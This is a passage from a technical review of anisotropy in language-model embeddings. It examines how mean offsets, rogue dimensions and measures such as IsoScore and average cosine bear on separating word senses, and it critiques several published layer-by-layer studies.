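For example, let $m$ have length 10 and let $a$ and $b$ have length 1, with a cosine of $c$ between them. The cosine between the full vectors is $(100 + c)/101$. Two senses whose components are at right angles have a cosine of 100/101 = 0.990 instead of 0, and even opposite components have a cosine of 0.980. The range from −1 to 1 shrinks to the range from 0.980 to 1, but the pairs keep the same order. A threshold of about 0.995 on the full vectors therefore separates the same pairs as a threshold of 0.5 on the components.

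This example also shows a weakness in Ethayarajh's adjustment, which subtracts $A$, the average cosine over random pairs. If $c$ averages 0 over these pairs, then $A$ is 100/101 and the cosine between two occurrences is $A + (1 - A)c$. Subtracting $A$ leaves $(1 - A)c$, which is still compressed. In a layer where $A$ is 0.99, a word's adjusted self-similarity can't exceed 0.01, even if all its occurrences have the same vector. Dividing the adjusted value by $1 - A$ would make layers easier to compare.

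Compression does cause some problems. Cosine similarity normally ignores the lengths of $a$ and $b$, but with a long offset it behaves like Euclidean distance, which depends on them. Suppose one word's components have length 1, another's have length 3, and the offset has length 10. Two occurrences of the first word in different senses, with components at right angles, have a cosine of 0.990. Two occurrences of the second word in the same sense, with components 60 degrees apart, have a cosine of only 0.959. No single threshold classifies both pairs correctly, and a test such as WiC applies one threshold to all words. Subtracting $m$ changes the cosines to 0 and 0.5, so a single threshold can then separate the pairs.

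Cosine similarity also misses differences along $m$. In the offset cloud from the previous section, (11, 0) and (9, 0) are as far apart as (10, 1) and (10, −1), but the first pair has a cosine of 1 and the second 0.980. In a real model, this blind spot covers only one direction out of several hundred. Rounding can also hide small differences in cosine. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, consecutive values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, which leaves only about five steps between 0.980 and 1.

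### What distances and classifiers preserve

The distance between $m + a$ and $m + b$ is $\lVert a - b \rVert$, whatever the offset $m$. The offset also doesn't affect whether a linear classifier can separate two senses. Such a classifier computes $w \cdot x + \beta$ and chooses a sense by the sign of the result. If $w$ and $\beta$ separate the senses without the offset, then $w$ and $\beta - w \cdot m$ separate them with it, and the outputs are identical.

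A linear classifier with a bias term can compensate for any invertible linear transformation followed by a shift, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If every vector $x$ becomes $Mx + t$, the classifier's weights $w$ become $w' = M^{-\top} w$ and its bias $\beta$ becomes $\beta' = \beta - w' \cdot t$. Even if such a transformation squeezes a round cloud of vectors into a thin needle, a linear classifier can still make every distinction it could make before. By contrast, the only linear transformations that preserve all cosines are rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

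Yao and colleagues point out an exception that matters for probing experiments. Researchers often train probes with a penalty on the squared length of $w$. If the coordinate that carries the sense shrinks by a factor of 10, the probe needs a weight 10 times as large, which increases the penalty on that weight by a factor of 100. A penalised probe may therefore miss sense information in a direction of low variance, so a failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent than a successful probe is that it is present.

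Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found a similar mismatch between cosines and probes in real models. They represented each sentence in two ways, as the average of its token vectors and as the vector of a special token at its start. In Electra and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, these two vectors were almost at right angles, yet linear probes did about equally well with either one on a range of language tasks. In a multilingual version of RoBERTa, the two vectors had a high cosine, but probes performed very differently on them. Offsets could explain both results. Two sets of vectors with different offsets can have low cosines even if they encode the same distinctions, and a long shared offset produces high cosines even if the sets encode different distinctions.

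### An irrelevant direction can reverse the order

Now suppose the first two coordinates are (1, 0) for one sense and (0, 1) for the other. A third coordinate is 5 or −5 for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as the word's position in the sentence. The four possible vectors give three kinds of pair. The last column of the table shows the cosines after standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

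| Pair | Senses | Raw cosine | Cosine after standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) | Same | −0.92 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) | Different | 0.96 | −1/3 |
| (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, −5) | Different | −0.96 | −1 |

By raw cosine, two occurrences with the same sense look almost opposite, and two with different senses look almost identical. Euclidean distance is also misleading, since the same-sense pair is 10 apart and the different-sense pair only 1.4. Subtracting the mean doesn't help, because the cosines are then −0.96 for the same-sense pair and 0.96 for the different-sense pair. But a probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives 1 for every occurrence of one sense and −1 for every occurrence of the other.

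The average cosine between random pairs of vectors is a poor guide to this problem. It is only 0.02 in a large sample of these vectors, so they are nearly isotropic by the most common measure. In the earlier example with an offset of length 10, the average was about 0.99, but cosine similarity still ranked pairs of senses correctly.

An irrelevant coordinate smaller than 5 can also reverse the order. If its values are $t$ and $-t$, the same-sense pair in the first row has a cosine of $(1 - t^2)/(1 + t^2)$, and the different-sense pair in the second row has a cosine of $t^2/(1 + t^2)$. The different-sense pair has the higher cosine once $t^2$ exceeds 1/2, the combined variance of the two sense coordinates, so the order reverses when the irrelevant coordinate varies more than the sense does. Real language models have a few coordinates with very large means or variances, called rogue dimensions,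 which could have this effect.

The damage such a coordinate does depends on the test. The nearest-neighbour method for word sense disambiguation compares an occurrence with the average vector of each sense. Here those averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), because the values 5 and −5 cancel, so the method assigns every occurrence to the right sense. A test that compares two single occurrences, as WiC does, does not average out the third coordinate. Even the nearest-neighbour method needs many labelled examples. With ten random examples per sense, the third coordinates of the two averages differ about four times in five, and Euclidean distance then gives the wrong sense for half of all occurrences.

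Standardisation restores the order in the table only because two coordinates depend on the sense and one doesn't. More generally, suppose that $p$ standardised coordinates depend only on which of the two senses the word has, $q$ depend only on something irrelevant, and every value is 1 or −1. The cosine is then $(p - q)/(p + q)$ for a same-sense pair that differs in every irrelevant coordinate, and $(q - p)/(p + q)$ for a different-sense pair that matches in all of them. The same-sense pair has the higher cosine only if $p$ is larger than $q$.

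Whitening standardises the coordinates and also removes correlations between them, so the variance is equal in all directions. In the example, it merges the two sense coordinates into one because they always change together. That leaves one sense direction and one irrelevant direction with equal weight, and both cosines become 0. Making a cloud isotropic therefore doesn't guarantee that cosine similarity reflects senses.

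### Do clusters require anisotropy?

The claim that embeddings can't be both isotropic and clustered, which Mickus and Attieh made with their co-author Stig-Arne Grönroos, rests on five steps:

1. Good clusters have small distances between points with the same label and large distances between points with different labels.
2. IsoScore is highest when the vector of variances, $\lambda$, points in the same direction as the vector of all ones.
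3. Maximising isotropy amounts to maximising the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points.
4. Clustering requires some of those distances to be small, so the two goals conflict unless every point has its own label.
5. A linear classifier works best when all points with the same label collapse into one, so it conflicts with isotropy too.

The mistake is in the third step. The cosine between $\lambda$ and the vector of all ones is

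$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert \lambda \rVert}$$

The sum of squared distances is proportional only to the numerator of IsoScore, which measures how large the cloud is rather than how evenly it spreads. Doubling every vector quadruples both the numerator and the denominator, so IsoScore does not change. Mickus and Attieh acknowledge as a limitation that they ignore the denominator, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

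The previous section gave a counterexample with four clusters and a long offset, but an equilateral triangle gives one without an offset. Three tight clusters of equal size, one for each label, are centered at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The variance is 1/2 along both axes and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so IsoScore is 1. The mean is at the origin, and the average random cosine is 0. Yet the cosine is about 1 within a cluster and −0.5 between clusters, and a linear classifier separates the clusters perfectly.

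The experiments in the paper support a narrower claim. Mickus and Attieh measured IsoScore and cluster quality after each of 1,000 updates to the same embeddings. Each quantity moved mostly in one direction, which almost guarantees the strong negative correlations they found. The two tasks that used sentence embeddings had only two or three labels. A follow-up with eight more tasks and three sentence-embedding models gave correlations between −0.84 and −0.94, but these tasks also had only two or three labels.

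When a word has far fewer senses than the embedding has dimensions, sense clusters that are tight enough can't also be highly isotropic. The IsoScore of $K$ point-like clusters in $d$ dimensions can't exceed $(K-2)/(d-1)$, and it reaches this limit only if the clusters spread evenly over $K - 1$ dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the limit is 0.001 for a word with three senses and 0.05 for a verb with 41. Reaching an IsoScore of 0.5 would take at least 386 senses.

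But a real word's vectors vary even within one sense, because they also reflect syntax, topic and much else. Senses can therefore be separable without making the word's cloud of vectors noticeably anisotropic. Suppose two senses form round, normally distributed clusters in 768 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 units apart. The best linear classifier is right 98% of the time. The gap between the centres raises the variance along one direction from 1 to 5, which only lowers IsoScore to 0.98.

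These clusters would do very poorly on the silhouette score, the measure of cluster quality that Mickus and Attieh used, which compares distances within and between clusters. Two occurrences are typically 39.2 units apart if they share a sense and 39.4 if they don't, so the score is about 0.005, where 1 is perfect. Isotropy thus conflicts with a high silhouette score when there are few labels, but not with accurate linear classification.

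If the midpoint between the two clusters is at the origin, cosine similarity also separates the senses poorly. The average cosine is 0.005 for same-sense pairs and −0.005 for different-sense pairs, while random variation in the other dimensions gives the cosine a standard deviation of about 0.036. On a balanced set of pairs, the best threshold would classify only 56% correctly.

The next table compares this cloud with the earlier ones. The cosine column gives the accuracy of the best single threshold on a balanced set of same-sense and different-sense pairs.

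| Cloud | Average random cosine | IsoScore | Cosine threshold | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of length 10, two senses at right angles | 0.995 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Irrelevant coordinate of ±5, two senses | 0.02 | 0.02 | 75% | 100% |
| Triangle, three senses | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Two broad clusters in 768 dimensions | 0 | 0.98 | 56% | 98% |

Cosine similarity separates the senses perfectly in the cloud that is most anisotropic by both measures, and does worst in one that is almost perfectly isotropic. Separation depends on how much of the variation between occurrences comes from the sense, which neither measure of anisotropy captures.

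### Many classes and few classes in trained networks

Trained networks can produce the triangle's geometry on a larger scale. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer vectors of each class converged towards their mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approached a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions. In that limit, the class means all have the same length, and any two have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For three classes, the cosine is −0.5.

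Training a linear classifier can therefore produce tight clusters that spread evenly over all the dimensions available to them. Whether the full space is isotropic depends on the number of classes. The last layer of ResNet152, an image classifier, has 2,048 dimensions, and a perfect simplex for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would have an IsoScore of 0.49 there. For ten classes in the 512 dimensions of the smaller ResNet18, the IsoScore would be 0.016.

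Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small language models on simple stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and vectors of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. They treated all contexts followed by the same token as one class. The class means can't form a perfect simplex because a language model's vocabulary has more entries than its vectors have dimensions. But in larger models, the classes became tighter relative to the distances between them, and the class means also spread more evenly in all directions. These classes are based on next tokens rather than word senses, and Wu and Papyan subtracted the overall mean, so their results don't rule out a large offset.

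Multiple-choice questions are an example of a task with few classes. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to five language models and collected the vector of the prompt's last token at each layer. In every model, IsoScore rose slowly, then fell sharply between two neighbouring layers, where the vectors also began to cluster by answer. On one set of questions, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from Qwen3-8B's vectors rose from 33% to 96% between those two layers. Steeper falls in IsoScore were associated with higher accuracy (the rank correlation between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy was −0.84).

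Coskun and colleagues then removed the top ten principal components at the layer just after isotropy falls, which made the vectors more isotropic. Accuracy dropped by up to 40%, though only slightly in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same at earlier layers had little effect. They conclude that the fall in isotropy matters causally. But the centres of four answer clusters vary in at most three dimensions, so removing ten components may have deleted the directions that distinguish the answers. The experiment therefore shows that high-variance directions can carry essential information, but it doesn't show that anisotropy itself is useful.

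The same risk applies to a single word. If its senses are the main source of variation among its occurrences, the top principal component of those occurrences will separate the senses, and removing it will merge them. If the top component reflects something irrelevant, as in the example with the coordinate of ±5, removing it makes the senses easier to tell apart. The component's share of the variance does not show which case applies, so finding out requires labels.

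### A model's predictions don't determine its cosines

Even without an irrelevant direction, a cosine may depend on details of training that don't affect what a model predicts. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a type of recommender system that predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their two vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item vector changes these to (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by 3 then keeps all the predictions the same as before.

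Whether training settles the scale depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers small. Steck and colleagues analysed two common choices:

- A penalty on the product of the two matrices of vectors leaves the scale of each coordinate free. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.
- A penalty on each matrix separately fixes the cosines. It remains an open question whether the resulting values are the best guide to similarity.

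In a simulation, 20,000 users chose among 1,000 items in five groups. Three reasonable ways of rescaling the same trained model gave very different patterns of cosines between items.

A language model gives token $y$ in context $x$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the model's final vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's vector in the output table. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, following earlier work, an invertible transformation of one set of vectors likewise leaves the probabilities unchanged if the other set is transformed to compensate. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows conversely that, if the vectors span the whole space in a suitable sense, the vectors of two such models with identical probabilities can differ only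 by an invertible linear transformation. An unpenalised linear probe would therefore find the same sense distinctions in both models' final vectors, but cosine similarity might separate the senses in only one of them.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated the effect in two small image classifiers. Cain transformed a hidden layer's vectors and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, but in a network that recognises handwritten digits, cosines changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, measured as the number shared divided by the number in either set, was 0.72. This corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not 28% as Cain states.

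Cain's work doesn't show that cosines between BERT's or GPT-2's contextual embeddings are arbitrary. Cain chose the transformations by hand, and the classifiers lacked a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale each vector according to its own size. An uneven stretch changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors, and adjusting the next layer's weights can't undo that. There is therefore much less freedom to transform the vectors that pass between layers, which researchers usually compare, than the final vectors.

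Within each layer, a transformer decides how much information to take from each token by computing dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues show that certain changes to the weights alter the cosines among these queries and keys without affecting the model's output or the vectors passed between layers. They add that the cosines are still facts about that particular trained model. To generalize about how a type of model represents meaning, researchers need to show that the pattern recurs when they train the model again from a different random start.

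## Layer-by-layer measurements of language models

A mean offset leaves word senses separable, but a dominant direction unrelated to meaning can make them hard to distinguish by cosine similarity, so it matters which of the two a real model has and in which layers. Most surveys give only part of the answer because they report either the average cosine similarity between random embeddings or how unevenly variance is distributed across directions.

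### ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

Ethayarajh compared the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, a slightly older model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer. ELMo reads a text one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards. It has two layers above an input layer, which computes each word's vector from its characters alone.

The sentences came from the SemEval semantic similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, where the same words recur in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon. Ethayarajh kept only words with at least five different contexts and estimated each average from 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors per layer.

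In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly sampled words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. The average also generally rose through the layers of BERT and ELMo, although it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. Only ELMo's input layer had an average near 0. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to computing vectors from context, or at least a by-product of it. Machina and Mercer dispute this in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*.

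These average cosines mainly reflect how far the mean vector is from the origin. When all vectors are scaled to length 1, an average cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a mean vector of length $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$.

### Three measures of contextuality

Ethayarajh also used three measures of how strongly context shapes a word's vectors. Ethayarajh adjusted each measure for anisotropy by subtracting a baseline computed from random words in the same layer.

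The first is self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for a word's different occurrences. After the adjustment, it fell from layer to layer in all three models and was close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors and that those in GPT-2's last layer are almost as context-specific as possible.

The subtraction largely explains the result for GPT-2's last layer, because adjusted self-similarity can't exceed 1 minus the average random cosine. That limit is about 0.4 in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8 and almost 0 in its last layer. Part of the decline in BERT and ELMo may have the same cause, because their average random cosines also tend to rise. A few coordinates with extreme values also contribute, as the next section explains.

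The second measure, intra-sentence similarity, is the average cosine between the words of a sentence and the sentence's mean vector. For a sentence with $n$ word vectors $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(n)}$ and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\mathrm{IntraSim} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \cos(\bar{x}, x^{(i)})$$

After the adjustment, this measure rose towards the upper layers of ELMo and mostly fell towards the upper layers of BERT, but in both models it stayed above 0.20 in all but one layer. It was about 0 in most layers of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that ELMo and BERT, but not GPT-2, represent words in the same sentence as more similar to each other than random words are.

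The baseline is too low for this comparison. It is an average cosine between two words, whereas the measure compares each word with a mean that includes the word itself. For $n$ vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines average $A$, intra-sentence similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)A}{n}}$$

Ten word vectors at right angles to each other would score 0.32, not 0. If random pairs average 0.4, ten random words would score 0.68, which is 0.28 above the baseline. An adjusted value a little above 0.20 therefore doesn't show that words in a sentence resemble each other. In GPT-2's middle layers, ten random words would score 0.20 above the baseline, so a result near 0 could mean either that words in the same sentence are less alike than random words or that a few very long vectors dominate the sentence mean.

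The third measure, maximum explainable variance, is the share of a word's variation that its first principal component accounts for. Ethayarajh defined it with the uncentred formula $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ over the word's occurrences. It is meant to show how well a single static vector could replace all of them. After adjustment for anisotropy, the average was below 5% in every layer of every model. Without the adjustment, it was still below 5% in ELMo and BERT, but about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

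These percentages can't come from the stated formula, because for $m$ occurrences of equal length with a raw self-similarity of $s$,

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \frac{1 + (m-1)s}{m} \ge s$$

In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word have a higher one, so the share must be above 60%. In ELMo's input layer, all occurrences of a word have the same vector, so the share must be 100%. Some step in the calculation probably subtracted the mean.

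Another of Ethayarajh's results suggests that a single vector can represent a word fairly well. Ethayarajh used the first principal component of each word's contextual embeddings as a static embedding and tested it on SimLex-999, a set of human similarity ratings. The vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, which are both static methods. Those from the last layers of BERT and GPT-2 scored 0.233 and 0.140.

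### Does each sense have its own vector?

Ethayarajh concluded from these measurements that the models do not simply assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. Ethayarajh argued that the first principal component would otherwise explain much more of the variance, and also pointed out that stopwords such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities of all words, although they have few senses.

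The conclusion that contextual models do not give each word sense one fixed vector is correct if taken literally. If a model had one fixed vector for each of a word's $K$ senses, the word's occurrences would vary around their mean in at most $K - 1$ directions. The first principal component would then explain at least $1/(K-1)$ of the variance, or 25% for a word with five senses. A word with one sense would have a self-similarity of exactly 1. The contextual layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 show neither pattern.

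Word senses can form separate clusters without each having one fixed vector. Take two round, normally distributed clusters in 768 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, and place their centres 12 units apart. The first principal component explains only 4.6% of the variance, because the variance in the other 767 directions adds up. A linear classifier would still misclassify only about one occurrence in a billion. The first component can therefore explain less than 5% of the variance even when the senses hardly overlap.

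The stopwords are good evidence that much of the variation between a word's occurrences is unrelated to its senses. "The" is a better example than "of" or "to", for which general dictionaries list many uses. However, variation within a sense doesn't rule out a gap between senses. Suppose a word has two equally common senses, with a cosine of 1 between occurrences of the same sense and 0.4 between occurrences of different senses. Its self-similarity is about 0.7, the same as that of a word with one sense whose occurrences all have pairwise cosines of 0.7. Telling these cases apart requires sense labels, which Ethayarajh's data did not have.

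### Clusters inside the cone

It is surprising that a model works well if nearly all of its vectors are so alike. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation based on the local structure of the embeddings. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them.

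Cai and colleagues measured isotropy locally by subtracting each cluster's mean from its vectors and recomputing the cosines. They argued that "isotropy indeed exists in the space" once the analysis accounts for the clusters. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, contrasted this result with earlier attempts to make the whole space isotropic. Whether the result holds for GPT-2 is disputed, as a later section discusses.

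A near-zero average cosine within a cluster is weak evidence of isotropy, because subtracting the mean almost guarantees it. The $N$ centred vectors of a cluster add up to zero, so the average dot product between two different vectors is

$$-\frac{1}{N-1} \times \text{(average squared length)}$$

For a cluster of 100 vectors, that is about −1% of the average squared length, whatever the cluster's shape. The average cosine behaves similarly if the lengths don't vary much.

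This also explains how a cluster can appear isotropic and still lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Such a cluster would usually be very anisotropic by IsoScore, because it would vary little in most directions.

The isolated clusters are more informative because they show that a narrow cone can contain distinct groups. But a group could correspond to a frequent word, a part of speech or a type of punctuation rather than a word sense.

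*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) extends the local measurement to vectors for whole invoices. In DeBERTa, the vector of the special token at the start of the text formed 52 clusters with the simplest invoice descriptions but only two when the input contained more text. Its effective dimensionality fell from 10 to 1, and cosines rose above 0.99. The main remaining direction reflected vector length rather than invoice content. The average cosine alone therefore doesn't show whether groups are well separated or have really collapsed, since high cosines can accompany either.

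### A peak in the middle layers

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) compared transformer encoders such as BERT, which read in both directions, with decoders such as GPT-2, which use only the preceding words. For each layer, they took batches of at least 4,096 token vectors from English Wikipedia text, subtracted the mean and calculated the first principal component's share of the variance.

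In the decoders, this share was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. The decoders included GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B, Llama 2 and OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. In the encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), it was much more uniform across layers.

The peak is compatible with Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2 is most anisotropic in its last layer, because Ethayarajh's average cosine includes the mean offset, which Razzhigaev and colleagues removed. In the upper layers, the offset can grow relative to the spread of the vectors even as the variance becomes less concentrated in one direction.

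The peak in anisotropy in the middle layers is the greater concern for separating word senses if the dominant direction there reflects something other than meaning. Razzhigaev and colleagues did not test whether it does, and they acknowledge that the consequences for practical tasks are still unknown.

They also followed several decoders through training. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the first component's share grew and then levelled off. Intrinsic dimension, a local measure of how many dimensions the vectors occupy, followed a different course. The estimate uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from a vector to its two nearest neighbours. If the vectors lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions,

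$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}$$

so the ratio tends to be closer to 1 when $d$ is larger. Averaged over layers, the intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the models first spread information over more dimensions and then compress it into more compact concepts. The measurements establish the rise and fall, but they include no test of what the vectors represent, so the part about concepts is speculation.

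### Llama models that read in both directions

In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied decoders adapted with LLM2Vec, which lets each token use the text on both sides of it and trains the model to fill in masked tokens. An optional second step, contrastive learning, trains the model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones. The unsupervised version pairs each sentence with a slightly different encoding of itself, while the supervised version uses labelled pairs.

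Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between randomly paired target words from the Word-in-Context test (WiC) in each layer. In the Llama models, it jumped in the second layer, then fell back and stayed fairly stable through the middle layers. It rose again towards the end, except in the version trained with unsupervised contrastive learning. In BERT, it rose steadily and spiked in the last layers.

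Feng and colleagues found that bidirectional attention raised the average cosine similarity in every layer of Sheared-Llama, a Llama model reduced to 1.3 billion parameters. They had expected it to reduce anisotropy, because earlier work had found BERT less anisotropic than GPT-2. They write in their conclusion that it increased isotropy, but this contradicts their results. Supervised contrastive learning raised the average further, while unsupervised contrastive learning lowered it.

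Unlike the other surveys, this one also tested word meaning. Feng and colleagues trained a small neural network to answer the WiC questions, giving it the cosine between the word's final-layer vectors, their coordinate-by-coordinate difference, or both vectors in full. With Sheared-Llama, only two combinations of model version and input outperformed both sizes of BERT. Both used the cosine and a version trained with contrastive learning. One of these versions, the supervised one, was the most anisotropic model in the comparison.

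The cosine still reflected differences in meaning despite its high average, because the classifier could adapt to the range of values, as a tuned threshold can. Feng and colleagues recommend the unsupervised version for tasks that compare vectors directly because it has the lowest anisotropy. That may be sensible when the threshold is fixed, but the WiC results provide little support for it, since both versions did well.

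The experiment doesn't show that anisotropy is harmless in general. Contrastive learning may have moved different senses further apart while also lengthening the offset, and the first effect could have outweighed the second. With bidirectional attention alone, Sheared-Llama's average cosine rose in every layer and its WiC scores fell, but the WiC scores of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose.

### Nine recent models in 30 languages

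Meyer and Buys measured the average cosine and IsoScore in nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used sentences in 30 languages and computed the average cosine from 1,000 pairs of tokens per layer.

Gemma 3's average cosine similarity was high in most layers but dropped sharply in the last, where GPT-2's is close to 1. The last layer of a decoder is therefore not always the most anisotropic, even by the measure Ethayarajh used. Meyer and Buys suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Gemma rescales its vectors both before and after each part of a layer, and its larger vocabulary may require final vectors that are easier to tell apart.

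Languages with less text available generally had higher average cosines. Meyer and Buys used a public web corpus to estimate the amount of text in each language, because the models' developers do not disclose their training data. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine was −0.95. In the final layer of Gemma 3 12B it was −0.25, and a quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B it was +0.80, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the final layer of all nine models, IsoScore correlated positively with the amount of text, from 0.25 to 0.88.

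Meyer and Buys interpret low cosines as better separation between individual vectors. The cosines alone don't show this, because a shared offset raises the average cosine without moving any two vectors closer together. How the models split words could also contribute to the differences between languages. Models tend to break words of less common languages into shorter pieces, which then recur in many unrelated words. The writing system may matter as well, since Amharic didn't fit the pattern for its amount of text and was the only language in the study that doesn't use the Latin alphabet.

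### Which results are comparable

The layer profiles come from different kinds of text and two different measures.

| Models | Vectors | Measure | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 | Words in short English sentences | Average cosine | Generally rises; near 1 in GPT-2's last layer |
| BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Tokens from Wikipedia | First component's share, mean subtracted | Fairly flat |
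| GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2, Falcon | Tokens from Wikipedia | First component's share, mean subtracted | Peaks in the middle layers |
| Llama models before adaptation | WiC target words | Average cosine | Jumps in layer 2, then levels off and rises at the end |
| Gemma 3 | Tokens in 30 languages | Average cosine | High until a sharp drop in the last layer |

The average cosines are only roughly comparable because WiC target words are ambiguous nouns and verbs, while running text contains many function words and punctuation marks. This difference could explain small gaps between models, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-2 and Gemma 3 behave in opposite ways in the last layer. An average cosine can't be compared with a share of variance, even for the same layer of the same model.

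The instructions in a prompt can also change how isotropic the embeddings are. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) gave the embedding model gte-Qwen2 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions. IsoScore was about 0.005 when the prompt asked for vectors suited to classification and 0.078 when it asked for vectors suited to judging similarity. Yet keeping only eight of the model's 3,584 dimensions barely reduced its accuracy on classification tasks. These vectors represent whole texts, but they are another example of very anisotropic embeddings that still separate a few categories.

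Comparing finished models also can't show what causes anisotropy. Gemma differs from Llama in architecture, vocabulary and training data, and any of these could explain its profile. The adapted Llama models are closer to a controlled experiment because they share a starting point, but their attention pattern and weights change together.

### The input tables of six recent models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters, but measured only their input tables, which hold each token's starting vector. Shravan reported the length of each table's mean vector and the average cosine between its vectors. The last column below is the square root of the average cosine. If a table's vectors have similar lengths, this approximates the length of the mean vector relative to a typical vector.

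| Model | Length of mean vector | Average cosine | Approximate relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has an unusually long mean vector. Shravan concludes that it is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, but this leaves out SmolLM2, and the ratio is about 10 when SmolLM2 is included. More importantly, the length of the mean depends on the scale of the table. Multiplying every vector by 10 makes the mean 10 times as long but doesn't change the cosines. GPT-OSS's vectors appear to be about 100 units long and Llama's about 1, so GPT-OSS's mean is shorter than Llama's relative to the length of its vectors.

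SmolLM2 is the outlier, with an average cosine of 0.45. Shravan attributes this high value to the model's small size and limited training. Limited training can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-1B was trained on the same amount of text, two trillion tokens, and its average is only 0.06.

These figures are not direct evidence about word senses, because an input embedding table, like a set of static embeddings, has only one vector per token.

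## The few dimensions behind most of the anisotropy

In the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models, one to three of the 768 coordinates account for most of the high average cosine similarity. These coordinates, called rogue or outlier dimensions, can also change which pairs of words appear similar.

### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) start from the fact that cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

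$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

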